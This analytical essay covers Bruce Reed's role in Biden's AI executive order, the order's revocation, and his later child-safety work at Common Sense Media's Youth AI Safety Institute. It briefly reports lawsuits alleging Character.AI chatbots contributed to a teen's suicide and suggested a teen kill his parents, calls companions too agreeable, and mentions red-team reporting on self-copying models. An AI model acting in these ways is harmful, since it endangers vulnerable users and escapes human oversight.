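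Andreessen later described meetings in May 2024 with "very senior people in the White House." In a clip that Klein played to Buchanan, he says these officials told him that in a second Biden term, two or three large companies would run AI under direct government control, with no startups. He again gave no names. He placed the officials in the "inner core," which could describe a dozen people, and his account does not indicate that Reed attended.

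Buchanan said that he had met Andreessen once, but was not sure whether it was in the conversation Andreessen was describing. He recalled that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He did not directly deny that anyone had said what Andreessen reported, and pointed instead to what the administration had done:

- The order had a long section on promoting competition.
- OMB's policy on buying AI encouraged agencies to use a wide range of vendors.
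- In mid-2024, after a public consultation, the administration concluded that there was not yet evidence to justify restricting models with freely available weights.

Buchanan conceded that the cost of ever-larger models favors big companies, but said the administration had been pushing against that.

Buchanan has the stronger argument about the policy. The decision on open weights, which came about two months after the meetings, is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop people from releasing AI code on the internet. The reporting rule was also poorly suited to building a cartel. OpenAI and Google had spent $78 million and $191 million, by the White House's figures, on computing power to train recent models, and few startups could afford training on that scale. A fixed limit would have covered more companies as computing got cheaper, but Commerce was supposed to keep updating it.

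An unnamed official's remark in a private meeting, remembered by one side, is not good evidence of what the administration had decided to do. Published policy can't rule out that an official speculated about a second term in the way Andreessen describes. He may well have heard something like it, and his firm's investments in AI startups gave him reason to take it badly.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and some of its deadlines had not arrived. For example, it gave the National Science Foundation until April 2025 to set up four new AI research institutes, and the agency had set up two by the order's first anniversary.

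Revoking Biden's order ended the Council and the instruction to Commerce to collect reports from developers, but it did not automatically cancel every action agencies had taken under the order. Trump addressed those actions in a separate order on January 23, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required his advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that got in the way of "America's global AI dominance." It also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two policies on using and buying AI.

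Some of the work survived, at least at first. OMB's policies were due to be revised, not immediately repealed. The AI Safety Institute still existed in March 2025, when Buchanan told Klein that its future was up to the new administration. Biden's order on data centers was also still in force then, and Buchanan thought the two parties agreed on that subject.

Trump's January 23 order also changed who was in charge. It gave the job of reviewing Biden's policies and writing a new AI plan to the President's science and technology assistant, a special adviser for AI and crypto, and the National Security Adviser, but not to the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy.

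## What Reed has said about AI's risks

In October 2023, Reed talked about AI's risks mainly by describing how much they worried the President. Since March 2025, he has spoken for himself and for Common Sense Media, mostly about children.

### October 2023

Reed told the Associated Press that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI. The AP quoted him in its report on Executive Order 14110, published on October 30, the day Biden signed the order. Reed said the President had seen fake pictures of himself and heard cloned voices, a technology Reed called "incredible and terrifying." It can turn three seconds of a person's speech into an entire fake conversation.

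Reed watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. If Biden hadn't been concerned before, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about." The film doesn't explain the policy, however, because it came out in July 2023, months after Biden's aides had started meeting on AI several times a week.

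Nearly all of this describes Biden's reactions. Reed himself used the word "terrifying", but he did not say which dangers he ranked highest or how likely he thought they were. Biden used the same three-second example at the signing and joked that a cloned voice could fool even its owner, according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023). So the example may have been a White House talking point as much as Reed's personal worry.

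Voice cloning also has little to do with the order's main compulsory rule. *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) lists fraud and disinformation among AI's harms in its opening section. But the red-team results that companies initially had to report concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence "real or virtual events," and models that copy themselves. Biden mentioned hackers and biological, chemical and nuclear risks in his speech, but Reed mentioned none of these in the remarks that the Associated Press printed. That is weak evidence of what Reed thought, since reporters choose their quotes and an aide promoting an order will pick examples that people can picture.

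In his other statement that day, quoted by Andrews in *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI*, Reed boasted that the order was "the strongest set of actions any government in the world" had taken to make AI safe and trustworthy. Biden made nearly the same claim at the signing. In December, Prabhakar told Fortune (2023) that the order was "the first broad cohesive action taken anywhere in the world."

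Reed's claim holds up in a comparison with the European Union, at least on the day he made it. The EU was still finishing its AI Act after more than two years of work. By the time Prabhakar spoke, it had released the Act, with rules for both companies and governments.

The comparison is harder with China, whose interim measures on generative AI had been in force since August 15, 2023. They applied to companies that offered such systems to the public, and required a security assessment for services capable of swaying public opinion. The American order demanded much less of companies. A Department of Commerce speech that week described the approach to the most advanced AI as "voluntary measures coupled with reporting requirements." Reed had a reasonable case if "strongest" means the number of subjects and agencies involved, but China had already gone further in what a government can make a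 company do. Reed may not have counted China's rules as safety measures, since they also serve to control political speech.

### The Mashable interview and a podcast

Common Sense Media announced on March 31, 2025, that it had appointed Reed to head its AI program. In an interview with Mashable, which Creative Collaboration's *Kids and AI* (2025) reprints, he called AI "exciting, amazing, sometimes terrifying." He argued that governments had limited time to protect children before companies' business practices became entrenched and harder to regulate.

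His main reason was social media. Companies had rushed ahead and ignored children's privacy and safety, he said, and "we ended up with a youth mental health crisis." Mashable noted that some experts doubt that social media drove the rise in mental health problems among young people. This is the most serious objection to Reed's argument, because he returns to the comparison in almost every interview. But the case for protecting children from chatbots doesn't depend entirely on the comparison with social media. Mashable also described lawsuits against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. One mother alleged that its product had contributed to her son's suicide, and another family alleged that a chatbot had suggested that a teenager kill his parents. These allegations concern chatbots directly, though they don't show how common such harm is.

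Reed also thought that testing products before release was in the companies' own long-term interest. Lawsuits bring bad headlines, scare investors and damage public trust. Companies may still need a law to make them test because, as Reed said in a later podcast, they can also make a quick profit by cutting corners.

Mashable asked Reed about Marc Andreessen's claim that Biden officials had wanted to take control of AI. Reed, who had attended many meetings with people from the industry, including Andreessen, said that nothing of the kind had happened in them. His denial was more direct than Ben Buchanan's. Reed added, "We didn't have the regulatory authority to overreach, even if we wanted to." He suspected that investors like Andreessen were really angry about the Securities and Exchange Commission's cases against cryptocurrency companies.

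The point about authority is weaker than it sounds, because Andreessen's complaint was about what officials planned for a second term, when they could have asked Congress for new powers. Even if Reed is right that cryptocurrency motivated Andreessen, Andreessen could still have reported the meeting accurately. Reed's denial matters mainly because he was in some of the meetings, although Mashable did not establish whether he was in the one Andreessen described.

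Reed gave his widest list of dangers on a podcast for leaders of professional associations, in the autumn of 2025 or soon after. The transcript is in Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*. He named:

- **Weapons and hacking.** AI could speed up cyberattacks and help someone create a "targeted pandemic." He called these "theoretical downsides" and thought AI would speed up defenses too.
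- **Jobs.** "We're woefully unprepared for this," he said. He expected AI to threaten lawyers and coders, who have spent years and a lot of money on training. Society might replace their incomes, but he worried more about people losing their sense of purpose, and suggested national service as one remedy.
- **Trust.** This was what he worried about most. He thought OpenAI's video generator Sora might be what finally made the public notice deepfakes.
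- **AI companions**, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. Reed called them the biggest current problem for children. A companion makes "a good fake friend," but is too agreeable to question a teenager's choices as a real friend sometimes would.

Against all this he set medical breakthroughs, which he thought could make AI worth the trouble by themselves.

The list includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, which he had not mentioned in his 2023 interview. He still did not mention models that copy themselves or escape human control. He said scams were clearly happening, but not "on the scale that I anticipated." This is a significant concession, because Biden had warned in 2023 that criminals would use cloned voices to get money from people's relatives.

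Reed was less careful with a statistic when he told the podcast that a third of young people would "rather talk to a chatbot than to an actual human." As his interviewer described the Common Sense Media research in May 2026, nearly a third found such conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, which would include teenagers who like both equally. In his own article that month, Reed wrote that a third would "just as soon" talk to a companion, which is much closer to that finding.

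### The Youth AI Safety Institute

On May 5, 2026, Common Sense Media launched a Youth AI Safety Institute, led by Reed, with a budget of $20 million a year. It sets standards for products that children use, tests the products and publishes ratings. Reed explained the idea on May 21 in an article for Tech Policy Press, *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (2026), and in an interview published the same day, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

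About a dozen countries already had AI safety institutes, but these concentrated on national security. Reed thought they were doing good work and that somebody should also test AI for harm to children. In his article, he draws on the history of product safety. Within a decade of the Consumer Product Safety Commission testing pajamas for fire resistance, deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year. After Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, toughened its hairdryer standards in the early 1990s, electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years.

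Reed's examples support testing, but only some resemble the Institute. Underwriters Laboratories and the insurers' group that crash-tests cars are private, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission is a federal regulator that can force a dangerous product off the market. Reed wrote that the Institute's work is "evaluation, not regulation," so the pajamas in his title are an argument for the laws he wants from Congress and the states.

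Chatbots are also harder to test than pajamas because, as Hendrix pointed out, companies update them constantly and they behave differently in different contexts. Reed agreed that this was a big technical challenge, but thought it was harder to agree on what is acceptable for a child of a given age. Once people agree on a standard, testers have something to measure against. This seems right, but a rating could still be out of date within weeks.

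The other obvious objection is that the Institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Reed replied that companies have no say in the tests or in what the Institute publishes, and that the companies it rates "yell" at Common Sense Media all the time. The ratings partly support him. By May 2026 Common Sense Media had rated OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk." Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, got the lowest rating, "unacceptable," which the Youth AI Safety Institute later also gave to the AI features in Google Search.

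Anthropic, a funder, got the mildest of these ratings. Claude may be safer for children, but a handful of ratings can't settle whether it is. Publishing the Institute's tests in enough detail for others to repeat them would be better protection against funders' influence. Money on this scale could also influence the ratings without anyone interfering in a test. Common Sense Media as a whole was a $34 million organization before the Institute opened, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*, so losing a large funder would hurt.

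Reed also spoke in Paris with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at an event recorded in OpenAI's *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026). He said companies should not build their business on keeping children on a chatbot for as long as possible. He argued that AI is "not like tobacco" because a company doesn't need to addict people young to keep them as customers. He asked companies to check users' ages, monitor what happens and alert parents when something goes wrong. He also came closer than before to a general warning about control, saying people would regret giving AI too much power or treating speed as "more important than human agency."

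In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) provided evidence for the age checks. It reports a representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. The figures show that the age limits don't work, but not how many of the children came to harm.

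Reed was less certain about schools. American parents thought, by 52% to 32%, that it was wrong to use AI in the classroom, and children disagreed by a similar margin. Reed joked that both groups agreed AI would make homework easier, and that only the parents minded. He told Hendrix that nobody would know for a while what AI does to learning. But schools had already bought laptops without getting better results, and he thought the risks of AI were much greater.

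### State laws and their critics

Reed would prefer national laws, but he told Hendrix that Washington was "largely absent." His alternative is to pass a strong law in California, where many of the companies are based, and let it become the standard for the country, as he believes the state's 2018 privacy law did. He praised California's and New York's laws on the safety of the most advanced models, and a California law that requires device makers and app stores to signal a user's age. Common Sense Media also wanted California to pass restrictions on chatbots that year.

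In 2025, Congress considered a budget bill provision that would have stopped this approach by barring states for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). Steyer, not Reed, issued Common Sense Media's statement against it (2025), and the Senate removed the provision that July.

Supporters of the ban had two good arguments, although they did not address them to Reed. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* warned that separate state rules would fragment AI policy. Reed's theory about California partly answers this, because companies that follow one strict law everywhere don't have to follow fifty different ones. But then California legislators are writing rules for people in Idaho, who can't vote them out. And if New York and Illinois also pass strict laws, companies may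 have to follow several at once.

The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argued that governments should enforce existing laws rather than single out AI. The lawsuits against Character.AI show that parents can already go to court. But a lawsuit usually comes after a child has been hurt, and Reed argues for acting earlier. He has the better case on age checks and safety tests for products aimed at children. It is less clear that every use of AI in hiring or housing needs its own law, and Reed has said much less about those uses.

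### From the White House to an advocacy group

Reed's new job changed how he described his work in the White House. In 2023 he promoted the order as the strongest action any government had taken. On the podcast he said "it was never a heavy handed regulation," and that its most important parts were the companies' voluntary commitments. Both descriptions can be true, because the order covered a great deal and required very little. But he had reason to make it sound powerful in 2023 and mild after Trump revoked it.

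Reed overstated the companies' cooperation when he told Hendrix that they had voluntarily agreed to all of the Biden administration's guardrails on frontier models. They had promised safety tests, but the reporting rule in Biden's executive order was compulsory and, according to Buchanan, surprised them.

Reed has also become freer to say that Washington is failing children, support particular state bills, and warn that executives might "go rogue" as some social media companies did. But his two roles are in tension. Common Sense Media lobbies for laws, while the Institute he runs is "not going to do advocacy," he told Hendrix. Readers of the Institute's ratings have to trust him to keep the two roles separate.

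Hendrix asked whether his views had changed since he left the White House. Reed said he was encouraged by how many governors of both parties supported protections for children, but he named no danger that he had come to see differently. He did speak more urgently about national security than he had on the podcast, where he called such risks theoretical. He attributed this to Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that had led the Trump administration to revive government review of advanced AI. Reed welcomed the change. Trump's Executive Order 14409 followed in June and expanded voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models without requiring companies to get a license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's.
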